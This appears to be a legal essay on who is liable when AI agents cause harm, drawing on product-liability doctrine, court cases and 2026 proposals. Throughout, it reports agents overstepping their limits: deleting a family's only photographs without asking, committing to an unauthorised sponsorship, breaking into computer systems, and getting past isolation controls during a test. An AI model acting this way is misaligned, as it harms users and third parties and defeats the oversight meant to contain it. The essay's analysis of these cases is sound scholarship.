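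Still, agents differ from bottles in a way that helps the developer. The exploding bottle is physically different from the others on the shelf, but the agent that deleted the photographs is identical to the one on the next customer's computer. It may have behaved differently only because of the request or because of chance. To apply the bottle rule, a court would have to treat each task as a separately manufactured unit, which is plausible but would be a real extension of the law.

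The view could also discourage ambitious specifications. Suppose two developers each have customers who would suffer an expected loss of €3 a year from an agent that never asks before deleting files. The first developer promises that its agent will always ask, and training achieves this 98% of the time. The expected loss falls to 6 cents, and the developer is strictly liable for all of it. The second developer promises nothing and lets its agent delete old files without asking. If a court finds that design reasonable because frequent prompts would have been too irritating, the second developer pays nothing, although its customers' expected loss is still €3, fifty times as large.

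A six-cent penalty is unlikely to deter anyone, but it gives developers a bad incentive to lower their specifications. That incentive is limited. When prompts are cheap and effective, a developer who leaves them out faces a design claim for the full €3, so lowering the specification doesn't help. The penalty falls only on developers who promise more than a reasonable design requires. Some of them would owe compensation anyway, since a seller who breaks an assurance to its customers may be liable for breach of warranty.

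A court could reduce the problem by counting only precise commitments as intended design, such as "ask before deleting a file that has no other copy" but not "minimise harm". But developers would then have a reason to stay vague. It may be better to use a published specification as evidence in a design claim. A developer who has written that an agent should ask before irreversible deletions will find it hard to persuade a jury that asking was impractical. This would still discourage developers somewhat from writing down good rules, but they would be liable only for an unreasonable product.

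### How courts have handled such claims so far

The three best-known American cases involve two chatbots and a driver-assistance system. They show how claimants challenge products that may have worked as their makers intended, though none involves an agent deleting files.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claim. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that the judge distinguished the chatbot's expressive content from its functional design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. They doubt the ruling will help much against purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in *Garcia*. But the distinction seems to favour the family in the photo case, since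 deleting a folder is hard to describe as expression. The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI* directly concerns a written specification. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued in San Francisco that August, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume that users meant well and not to ask them what they intended. An amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had earlier instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but later instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. OpenAI denies liability and has argued that Adam misused the product.

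If those allegations are right, arguing that the model followed its specification would not help OpenAI much, because the parents' complaint is partly about what the specification required. Two conflicting rules would also make it hard to say what following the specification meant. These remain allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that bereaved families were still suing OpenAI in a San Francisco court.

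*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a verdict. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot system on went through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was looking for a phone he had dropped. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a jury found a defective design and a failure to warn, and assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

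*Benavides* is the best evidence that a jury will hold a company liable for a partly autonomous system without finding that any particular car departed from its design. It also shows that a user's carelessness doesn't necessarily clear the company of liability. But it is one verdict about a fatal crash, and the punitive damages make it a poor guide to what a developer would pay for lost photographs.

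More rulings will probably follow. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. But not every AI lawsuit will test the law of design defects. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), over that year's break-ins by AI agents, relies on unfair competition law instead.

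### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a developer whose agent deviated from its specification cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided for itself not to ask. Since 1 January 2026, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

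As far as its staff knew, the argument had not succeeded anywhere when the legislature acted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites one failed attempt, from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

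TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text expressly preserves those arguments. The bill also does not lighten claimants' burden of proof, as the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported it, acknowledged.

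AB 316 therefore has no direct effect on a developer whose defense is that the agent followed its specification, which is nearly the opposite of saying that the agent acted on its own. In the variant, the developer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that the family gave a careless instruction, or that nobody could have foreseen that an agent trained to ask about documents would fail to ask about photographs.

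The foreseeability argument is likely to cause the most trouble, because it can restate the forbidden defence. "The agent did this by itself" and "we could not have known that the agent would do this" may rest on the same evidence. Developers already make similar arguments. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That case concerns a user's crime and falls outside California's statute, but a developer could say the same about an agent's own conduct. A California court would then have to decide how specifically the developer must have been able to foresee the harm. Hardly any developer could predict the loss of one family's wedding pictures, but all of them could foresee that an agent with permission to delete files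 will sometimes delete the wrong ones.

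## The view that only undiscoverable defects should be excused

European product law treats a developer's ignorance more strictly. The producer pays for accidents caused by its defective products, including accidents it could not have prevented. As a compromise, the development-risk defence shifts the loss to the victim, but only if the producer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

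The defence has been part of EU law since 1985. The revised directive keeps it in different words and still gives member states some room to opt out. The best-known decisions concern blood, mineral water and airbags rather than software, but the judges had to decide what a producer must have been unable to know, a question that matters a great deal for AI agents.

### From thalidomide to the 1985 directive

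The defence originated with the thalidomide disaster. From 1957 a German company sold the drug over the counter as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for nausea. In Germany 4,000 babies had malformations as a result, according to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024).

Lawmakers disagreed about whether to excuse undiscoverable defects. Germany's 1976 Medicines Act made drug companies liable even for risks that nobody could have detected. *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* confirms that Germany's separate regime for licensed medicines does not allow this excuse, known as the development-risk defence. In September 1976 the European Commission proposed a similar rule for products in general, under which manufacturers would be liable even if the science of the day could not have shown the product to be defective.

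In 1979 the European Parliament proposed the opposite. Under its amendment, a manufacturer would escape liability by proving that the state of science and technology had not allowed anyone to recognise the defect. A later draft dropped the amendment, but governments kept arguing, and the directive they adopted in July 1985 was a compromise. Article 7(e) contained the defence, and Article 15 allowed any member state to leave it out.

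Scholars still usually cite thalidomide as an example of a development risk, but it isn't obvious that the drug would qualify. A court would have to decide whether the tests available in 1957 could have revealed the danger, and it wouldn't matter whether the company had run them.

### Whether victims should bear the cost of the unknowable

*Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (2004) is the fullest attempt to measure the defence's effects. Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues at the Rosselli Foundation, a research institute in Turin, wrote it for the European Commission and favoured keeping the defence.

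One of their arguments concerns insurance. An insurer can price a known danger, such as the loss of one €3,000 archive a year for every 1,000 users, but it has no loss rate for a danger nobody has thought of. The losses may also arrive together. A hidden defect in an agent used by a million people could wipe out a million archives in a week, at a cost of €3 billion. Alaimo and colleagues concluded that no insurance against development risks would exist in the industries where those risks matter most.

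They also argued that the defence protects innovation. They predicted that without it, companies would put more effort into improving their production processes and existing products, and less into basic research and radically new products.

The evidence for this prediction is thin. The researchers contacted 291 companies, consumer groups, experts and government bodies, and 89 responded, including only 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations. Those 24 had an obvious interest in keeping the defence. Comparing countries would have given better evidence, but only Finland and Luxembourg had full strict liability, and their markets were too small for the researchers to learn much from them. Liability also depends on where a company sells its product, so most large European companies faced the same mixture of rules wherever they were based. Although the researchers expected abolition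 to raise insurance costs in some industries, they found no difference in insurance rates between countries that had implemented the directive differently.

The third argument is fairness, and the 1985 directive's preamble refers to "a fair apportionment of risk" between producer and victim. It seems harsh to make a company pay for a defect that no scientist could have discovered. But strict liability was never based on blame, and a company that must pay for an accident it foresaw but could not prevent is just as innocent as one that did not know of the risk.

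Consumer groups replied that the victim is innocent too and has nobody to share the loss with, whereas a producer can spread it over all its customers through the price. This is persuasive when losses are rare. If an undiscoverable defect destroys one €3,000 archive among a million customers, compensation costs 0.3 cents per customer. If it destroys every customer's archive, compensation costs €3,000 per customer, which no plausible price for a file agent would cover. The consumer groups are right about isolated accidents, but the defenders of the excuse have a much better case when one mistake can hit everyone at once, which is a realistic worry with software.

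In February 1986 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government whom a victim should turn to when the defence succeeds. Hansard's *HL Deb 03 February 1986 vol 470 cc998-9WA* (1986) records Lord Lucas's answer that other remedies would remain, such as a buyer's contractual rights against the seller. That answer is of little help to someone who bought nothing, such as a company whose systems another firm's agent has broken into.

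Alaimo and colleagues suggested compensation funds, with public and private money, for victims whom the defence leaves without a remedy. Alternatively, they proposed denying the defence to producers that had been negligent in investigating and reducing unknown risks. They also conceded that the defence can sometimes give companies too little reason to advance safety research. If an entire industry declines to investigate a danger, all of its members may be able to plead ignorance.

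### Whose knowledge counts

A producer cannot use the defence merely because it, or everyone else in its industry, did not know about the danger. The leading authority is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 had reworded the defence to refer to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company that took its industry's standard precautions would escape liability.

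The European Court of Justice held that the test under the directive is objective. The law presumes that the producer knows the state of science and technology in general, including its most advanced level, as long as that knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation.

The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, had illustrated this limit with two researchers. An American researcher publishes in an international English-language journal, while an Asian researcher publishes only in Chinese, in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. It would be unreasonable to expect a European producer to know about the Chinese article. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation has made this excuse harder to believe.

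Despite this reading of the directive, the Commission lost. The British statute put the burden of proof on the producer and did not limit the kind of knowledge that counted. It also required judges to interpret its provisions in line with the directive, and the Commission couldn't cite any case in which a British court had got the test wrong.

The difference between this test and negligence can decide a case. Suppose that a year before the file agent went on sale, a university laboratory published a paper showing that agents of this type tend to mistake family photographs for clutter. No developer read the paper or tested for the problem. A court that judged the developer by its industry's usual practice might excuse it. Under the Court's test, the developer would be liable because the knowledge existed and anyone could have found it.

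### When the producer knows the danger but cannot find the faulty unit

In June 1990 a nine-year-old German girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a bottle exploded and splinters of glass injured her left eye. Employees at the company that had refilled the bottle looked at the bottles several times, a machine shone light through the base and neck of each one, and a pressure chamber tested them before filling. The lower courts accepted that no system could catch every hairline crack and dismissed the girl's claim.

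Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1995), held that a water bottle that exploded was defective because consumers expect bottles not to explode, even if hairline cracks are impossible to find. The court gave two reasons why the development-risk defence could not help the company. The defence covers only dangers in a product's design, whereas this crack was a manufacturing fault that inspectors had missed. The trade had also long known that refillable bottles could explode.

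The same judgment shows how much easier this made the girl's case. Her claim for pain and suffering required proof of fault, so the BGH sent it back for a new hearing on matters such as the pressure in the chamber and whether inspectors could check four bottles a second. Her claim for material losses required no such proof, and the company was liable.

A Dutch court reached the opposite result in *Hartman v Sanquin* (1999). A patient had received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The donor had probably caught the virus so recently that no test could yet detect it. The blood foundation put the chance of such an infection at one in a million, according to the London institute BIICL in *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*. The Amsterdam court found the blood defective because the public did not know about that small risk and had a right to expect blood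 without HIV. But it allowed the defence, reasoning that the defence covered unavoidable risks as well as unknown ones, and that there was no scientific way to detect the virus at that stage.

Two years later the English High Court had to choose between the German and Dutch approaches. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before the UK introduced screening in September 1991. Doctors already knew that donated blood sometimes carried the infection, but for much of the period they couldn't tell which bags did. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* reports that both sides accepted the European Court's test of the most advanced accessible knowledge. They disagreed about whether the defence protects a producer that knows about a danger but can't identify the dangerous units.

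Mr Justice Burton held that once accessible information had revealed that some blood was infected, the defence was no longer available for any of it. BIICL considers this correct and thinks the Amsterdam court was wrong to dismiss the patient's claim.

The Dutch reading has some support in the wording of Article 7(e), which mentions discovering "the existence of the defect". A hairline crack or a virus in a particular bag is a defect whose existence nobody could discover. But the English and German reading fits the purpose of the defence much better. A blood service that expects to infect one patient in a million can set aside money, buy insurance, warn doctors or look for a better test, even without knowing which patient will be infected. A producer that doesn't know the danger exists can't do any of these things, which is the best reason for excusing it.

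Burton and the German judges disagreed about manufacturing faults. Burton thought the defence could cover an individual faulty unit as well as a bad design, provided nobody yet knew about that kind of fault. In practice this would usually protect a producer only until the first such fault became known. In Germany even the first victim of an unknown manufacturing fault can recover damages.

### How broadly to describe the danger

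Lawyers can make almost any accident sound unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dealt with this tactic in a 2009 judgment, which DGUV, the umbrella body for the country's statutory accident insurers, reprinted as *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). The side airbags in a driver's car had inflated without a crash. He said the car had been bumping over potholes at the time, and that the airbags had injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke.

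The court held that the manufacturer could not rely on the defence, which requires the general risk of the chosen design to have been unknowable. Manufacturers already knew that airbags could go off at the wrong time, so it did not matter whether anyone could have predicted that these sensors would react to these potholes.

The manufacturer could still win, however. The court sent the case back to the lower court, which still had to consider whether the car was defective at all, given the available alternatives and the warnings the manufacturer could have provided.

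Passing an inspection doesn't establish the defence either. In a later case, the lower court had found that a hot-water appliance could explode when the water level was too low. The manufacturer argued that the model had earned a German safety mark and that an inspector had found nothing wrong with the unit involved. The BGH (2013) rejected this argument. *Kommentar zum BGH-Urteil vom 05.02.2013* (Burckhardt, 2013) reproduces the court's key reasoning that the inspectors' failure to notice the danger does not prove it was undiscoverable with accessible knowledge. A developer whose agent had passed an outside audit would have the same difficulty.

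### Two New Jersey decisions on unknown dangers

New Jersey's supreme court briefly rejected this excuse. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them. The companies wanted to argue that nobody had known of the danger when they sold the products. The court did not allow that argument, even assuming it was true.

The court offered three reasons. Manufacturers could spread the losses among the people who benefited from the product. Liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, which would improve the state of knowledge. And trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be expensive and would confuse juries.

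The court retreated from *Beshada* two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had taken the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child, and it had turned her teeth grey. The manufacturer said it had not known of this side effect at the time. The court decided that a drug company's duty to warn depends on what it knew or should have known, and limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it held the company to the standard of an expert in the field and required it to prove that the information had not been reasonably available.

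*Feldman* is close to the European defence, since both put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Its standard of knowledge is slightly less demanding, because information that was "reasonably available" may fall short of the most advanced knowledge anywhere. The later Restatement helps manufacturers more, because the victim normally has to prove that the risk was foreseeable. If the evidence about what scientists knew is evenly balanced, the victim loses under the Restatement but wins in Europe and under *Feldman*.

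### Why following the specification is beside the point

The development-risk defence depends on what people could have known, so a developer cannot establish it by showing only that its agent followed the specification. Four variations on the file agent illustrate this, and the agent is defective in all of them.

| | Available knowledge could have revealed the danger | Nobody could have discovered the danger |
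|---|---|---|
| The agent followed its specification | The two-year rule deletes the archive. The developer pays. | The agent moves old photographs to a new type of memory chip, as specified, and an unknown physical effect later erases them. The developer is excused. |
| The agent broke its specification | The developer's own tests had shown that the agent often fails to ask before deleting photographs. The developer pays. | An unknown physical effect in the computer's processor makes the agent skip the required question. The developer is probably excused. |

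The outcome depends only on the column. The one doubtful cell is the bottom right, because a German court would also ask whether the fault was in the design.

In the original photo case, the defence fails easily because no scientific advance was needed to see that a file unopened for two years may still be precious. OpenAI's 2025 behaviour document also warned about irreversible deletion, so the knowledge was accessible and specific to AI agents. The developer therefore could not claim that nobody knew of the risk, though it could still deny that the agent was defective.

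Proving that the agent followed its specification may even weaken this defence. If the developer shows that its agent deleted the archive by applying a precise written rule, the developer also shows that anybody who read the rule could have predicted the deletion, which makes the defect harder to call undiscoverable.

The developer has a stronger case for being excused in the variant where the agent was supposed to ask and didn't, because nobody wrote that behaviour into the specification. Much would depend on whether the court followed the airbag decision and described the danger broadly, as an agent skipping a required question, or accepted the developer's narrower description of an agent that asks about documents but not photographs.

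### The British review

The UK kept the defence after leaving the EU. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, is now reviewing it as part of a wider project on product liability. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call for balancing innovation and business confidence against the protection of consumers and third parties. According to the law firm Freshfields, the review raised the question of whether the defence needs amending for products that producers update over time. The firm warned against "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms", which it thought would make the UK less attractive for investment.

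The Law Commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026. According to its project page, *Product liability*, it provisionally proposes to keep all the existing defences, which include the development-risk defence, and update them to work for digital products.

Other parts of the package would help the family in the photo case more. The Commission would treat software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them, and would allow compensation for the destruction of data. If a claimant faces exceptional difficulty with evidence, the court could presume the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament late that year.

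## The view that the developer should pay whatever the specification said

If an agent moves a family's photographs to a new type of memory chip, and a physical effect unknown to science later erases them, the family gets no compensation under the development-risk defence. The broadest form of a rule with no excuse would make the developer pay for that loss, and also for deletions under a two-year rule that a court considers sensible.

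People who think the developer should pay whatever the specification said point to the developer's profits, the danger of the activity, or the law on employers and employees. These arguments cover different harms and don't always imply that the same company should pay.

### Making whoever profits bear the cost

Enterprise liability is the idea that a business that makes money by exposing people to a risk should pay for the resulting injuries, just as it pays for wages and electricity. Its classic statement is Justice Roger Traynor's concurrence in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle broke in a California waitress's hand. The majority found for her under negligence law, but Traynor would have held the company liable even without negligence. He reasoned that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the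 cost among the public.

Suppose again that one user in 1,000 loses a €3,000 archive each year, and that the only way to prevent this is a set of prompts whose expense and irritation amount to €4 per user. Leaving out the prompts is then a reasonable design, so the family gets nothing under the rule of unreasonable design. Under enterprise liability, the developer pays the family €3,000 and adds about €3 a year to everyone's price. With a million users, losses still total €3 million a year, but all the customers share them instead of 1,000 families bearing €3,000 each.

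The argument is most convincing when the victim gets no benefit from the agent. A company broken into by someone else's agent never chose that agent and had no say in its price. With such victims in mind, the law professor Keith Porcaro argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that strict liability would keep AI companies from "socializing their costs". The family's claim is weaker, because the family wanted an agent that worked without interruptions and got one. Under enterprise liability, the family in effect buys compulsory insurance, and customers who keep backups pay the same premium as those who don't.

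Several companies may profit from the same agent, including the model's supplier, the software firm that built the agent and the business that deployed it. A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would let victims recover damages from any of the responsible companies. Those companies would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A frontier developer could not use its contracts to shift its own liability onto business customers.

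A bigger problem is that the principle is too broad. Every successful business causes losses to someone, if only to its competitors, and nobody thinks it should pay for all of them. Courts have therefore used the principle mainly to justify narrower rules, such as liability for defective products.

### Activities that stay dangerous however careful people are

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage from flying debris even if it took every precaution. American law calls blasting an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, courts weigh six factors to decide which other activities qualify. The table applies these factors to a company testing an agent that can break into computer systems and to one selling the file agent.

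| Factor | Testing an agent that can hack | Selling the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Arguable | Weak: one user in 1,000 each year |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes, if it reaches a bank or a hospital | Painful for the family, but small in money |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed | Weak: a targeted prompt prevents most losses |
| Activity is not in common usage | Yes, few companies do it | No |
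| Unsuitable location | Yes, if the test system can reach the internet | No |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed | No |

The later *Restatement (Third)* has only two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category. Models are getting better at exploiting security flaws, and safeguards are bound to be imperfect because the models are complex, don't always behave the same way and accept almost any input. Some risk to other people's systems therefore remains whatever the developer does. He adds that strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to decipher cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care required, as they would have to in a negligence case.

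Porcaro's main example is the series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which he says followed a test with few safeguards. This weakens his argument, since better safeguards might have prevented the break-ins. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a rail tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that care in handling or maintaining the car could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI's account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports Porcaro a bit more. OpenAI acknowledges that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but reports that the models also got past controls meant to isolate them. If those controls were as good as anyone could build, the risk remained despite reasonable care.

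Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data or financial loss. Common usage is another obstacle. Driving falls outside the doctrine because nearly everyone does it, even though cars kill far more people than dynamite does. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are already deploying AI agents.

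The doctrine may also not apply to the developer. It covers whoever carries on the dangerous activity, and American courts have generally refused to extend it to companies that make and sell guns. Porcaro himself suggests that the model's user and the provider that hosts it should be liable. When OpenAI tests its own model on its own servers, it is the developer, the host and the user. But if a bank runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the bank is the host and the user, and the developer might owe nothing.

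### Treating the agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Suppose a removal firm tells its crew to throw away any box that nobody has opened for two years, and the crew throws away a customer's wedding album. If the firm proves that the crew followed orders, it makes the customer's case easier, because it shows that the crew was doing the firm's work.

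An employer often has to pay even when the employee disobeyed instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to obstruct a rival, although his employer had expressly forbidden this. The company still had to pay because he was doing his job, though badly. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes photographs without asking the required question is still doing its job of clearing the disk. An employer usually avoids liability only if the employee goes on what lawyers call a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes.

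Software is not an employee in law, so courts would have to extend the doctrine or legislators would have to change it. In his 2023 article *Employed Algorithms*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed that a company should answer for an algorithm as it does for an employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. A developer that runs the file agent on its own servers, charges a subscription and can change the agent's behaviour overnight would probably meet both conditions. If a bank customises and runs an agent for its own business, the bank would more naturally be treated as the employer.

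Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses employment law differently, comparing the user to the person who hires the worker. Someone who controls how a worker does a job is normally an employer and pays for the worker's wrongs, while someone who asks only for a result has hired an independent contractor and generally doesn't pay for the contractor's wrongs. A user who tells an agent to free some disk space has asked for a result and left the method to the agent. Yao would therefore hold the developer or deployer responsible for a dangerous method, rather than automatically blaming the user.

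In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao argues that a request for meetings doesn't authorise a five-figure payment. If the agent's makers set no spending limit and didn't require it to ask first, they may be liable.

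To sort such cases, Yao would have a court examine the log of the agent's actions and ask four questions about the step that did the harm. In the original photo case, they come out as follows:

1. Did a person set an overall goal? Yes, to free disk space.
2. Does a chain of ordinary steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Yes, since deleting files frees space.
3. Did the act fall within the agent's permissions? Yes, because of the two-year rule.
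4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible, without confirmation? Yes.

The last answer matters most. Yao proposes that an agent should describe any irreversible or otherwise high-risk act and get the user's approval before carrying it out. An agent with the two-year rule does not meet this standard, even though it followed its specification. In the variant, the agent broke its own rule, so the answer to the third question may change. The developer is still responsible because the agent didn't ask for approval.

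Suppose instead that the agent, told to free space, posted the photographs on a public website to find out which ones strangers liked. No chain of steps connects this to the family's request, so Yao would call it a frolic. In ordinary employment law, a frolic releases the employer from liability, but in Yao's scheme it releases the user and makes the developer strictly liable for designing an agent that could depart from its task in this way. So it matters a great deal whether a court compares the developer to the worker's employer or to the supplier of a defective tool, because a developer treated as an employer could argue that its agent had gone on a frolic. That argument sounds much like the "it acted autonomously" defence that California has banned.

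Yao's account is useful for analysing a case, but it does not rule out every excuse, because a developer that built good confirmation steps could still escape liability for some losses. If a user knowingly switched those steps off, Yao would let the court reduce the user's compensation or sometimes refuse it. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that alert fatigue may make the confirmations less effective.

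### What the victim would still have to prove

Even if the specification is irrelevant, the family has to show that the agent caused the loss. If the disk was about to fail and destroy the photographs anyway, the deletion may have caused them very little loss. They also have to show that the law compensates that kind of loss, and it may not compensate sentimental value.

The rule also needs some standard for the agent's conduct, because agents play a part in many losses that are nobody's fault. If an agent sells shares on its user's instructions and the price then doubles, the agent has caused a loss in the ordinary sense. A developer that had to pay for this would be insuring its customers against losses from their own decisions.

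An obvious standard, which fits vicarious liability, is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable. This would fill a gap identified by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil fears an agent could commit an act that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody legally responsible. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

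The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities has a different limit, in that it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened mother minks on a nearby farm into killing their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to impose strict liability because the risk of such a reaction is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous.

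These standards give very different results.

| What the agent does | Developer pays for any loss the agent causes | Developer pays if a human would be liable | Developer pays only for abnormal dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only copy of the photographs under the two-year rule | Pays | Probably pays | Doesn't pay |
| Moves the photographs to a chip with an undiscoverable fault | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
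| Sells shares as instructed, and the price doubles | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Finds the family a cheaper electricity supplier, so the old one loses a customer | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Breaks into another company's systems to finish a task | Pays | Pays | Pays, if courts extend the doctrine to AI |

The second column is indefensible because it would make the developer compensate an electricity company for losing to a cheaper rival. The third column looks much more sensible. A human assistant who deleted the photographs without asking would probably be careless, as under Abbott's reasonable-person test. An employer who had set the two-year rule would then be responsible for both the rule and the assistant's act. The result is the same in the variant.

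But this standard also excuses the developer in the faulty chip case, because a careful person would have moved the photographs in that case too. Someone who wants the developer to pay for undiscoverable faults therefore has to defend a broader standard. The most promising one is liability for any defect, without a development-risk defence, as in Germany's law on licensed medicines.

### Blame, the user's share and other technologies

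Vicarious liability already makes blameless employers pay, though many people find it unjust to make a developer pay when it did nothing wrong. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that a victim should recover if the defendant exposed them to a much greater risk than the victim imposed in return. This argument fits the company that suffers a break-in, since the company exposed the developer to no comparable risk, but it fits the family less well because they chose to run the agent.

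The objection from blame is much stronger when a court can punish the developer. A court condemns the developer when it imposes a prison sentence or punitive damages, so these punishments should depend on fault even if ordinary compensation does not.

Another worry is that users will stop taking responsibility for what they ask agents to do. A court can deal with ordinary carelessness by dividing the loss. If it finds the family 20% responsible for ignoring a warning to keep backups, the developer pays €2,400 of the €3,000. In a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Pearson (2026) goes further to protect users and proposes a "negligence shield" for them, citing how unpredictable and complex AI models are.

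If someone deliberately tells an agent to wipe a flatmate's laptop, that person should pay, but may have no money. Whether the developer should pay instead is unsettled. An earlier US federal policy framework, as summarised by The Fulcrum, opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Someone who thinks the specification is irrelevant can still accept an exception for misuse, because the exception depends on what the user did. But the flatmate could argue that an agent is badly designed if it wipes a laptop on the orders of someone who doesn't own it.

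The third complaint is that strict liability would single out AI. Suppose a cleaning program with no AI in it deletes everything unopened for two years. If the family can recover only when the program contains a neural network, the law treats identical losses differently for no good reason. This is a serious objection to a special rule for AI in the photo case. It has less force against a rule for agents that break into systems their developers never chose, since ordinary software hardly ever does that. Legislators could also avoid the problem by applying the rule to any product that is both autonomous and dangerous.

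### The American proposals of autumn 2026

The Trump administration has increasingly presented liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He was defending existing liability law, which allows several excuses, although his words taken literally describe a rule with none.

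Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents. The most detailed account of it is a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the main federal hacking statute and create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

- Operators, meaning those who run an agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
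- Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.

Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might even go to prison.

Despite its tough language, the bill sets a negligence rule for developers. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Hawley had described the target as products made in a "reckless kind of way", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The specification would matter only as evidence. If the developer used it to instruct an agent to find the answers to a test by any available means, and the agent broke into a system to get them, the specification would show how poor the developer's precautions were. The family could not use the bill, because an agent that deletes files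 on its owner's computer with permission is not hacking.

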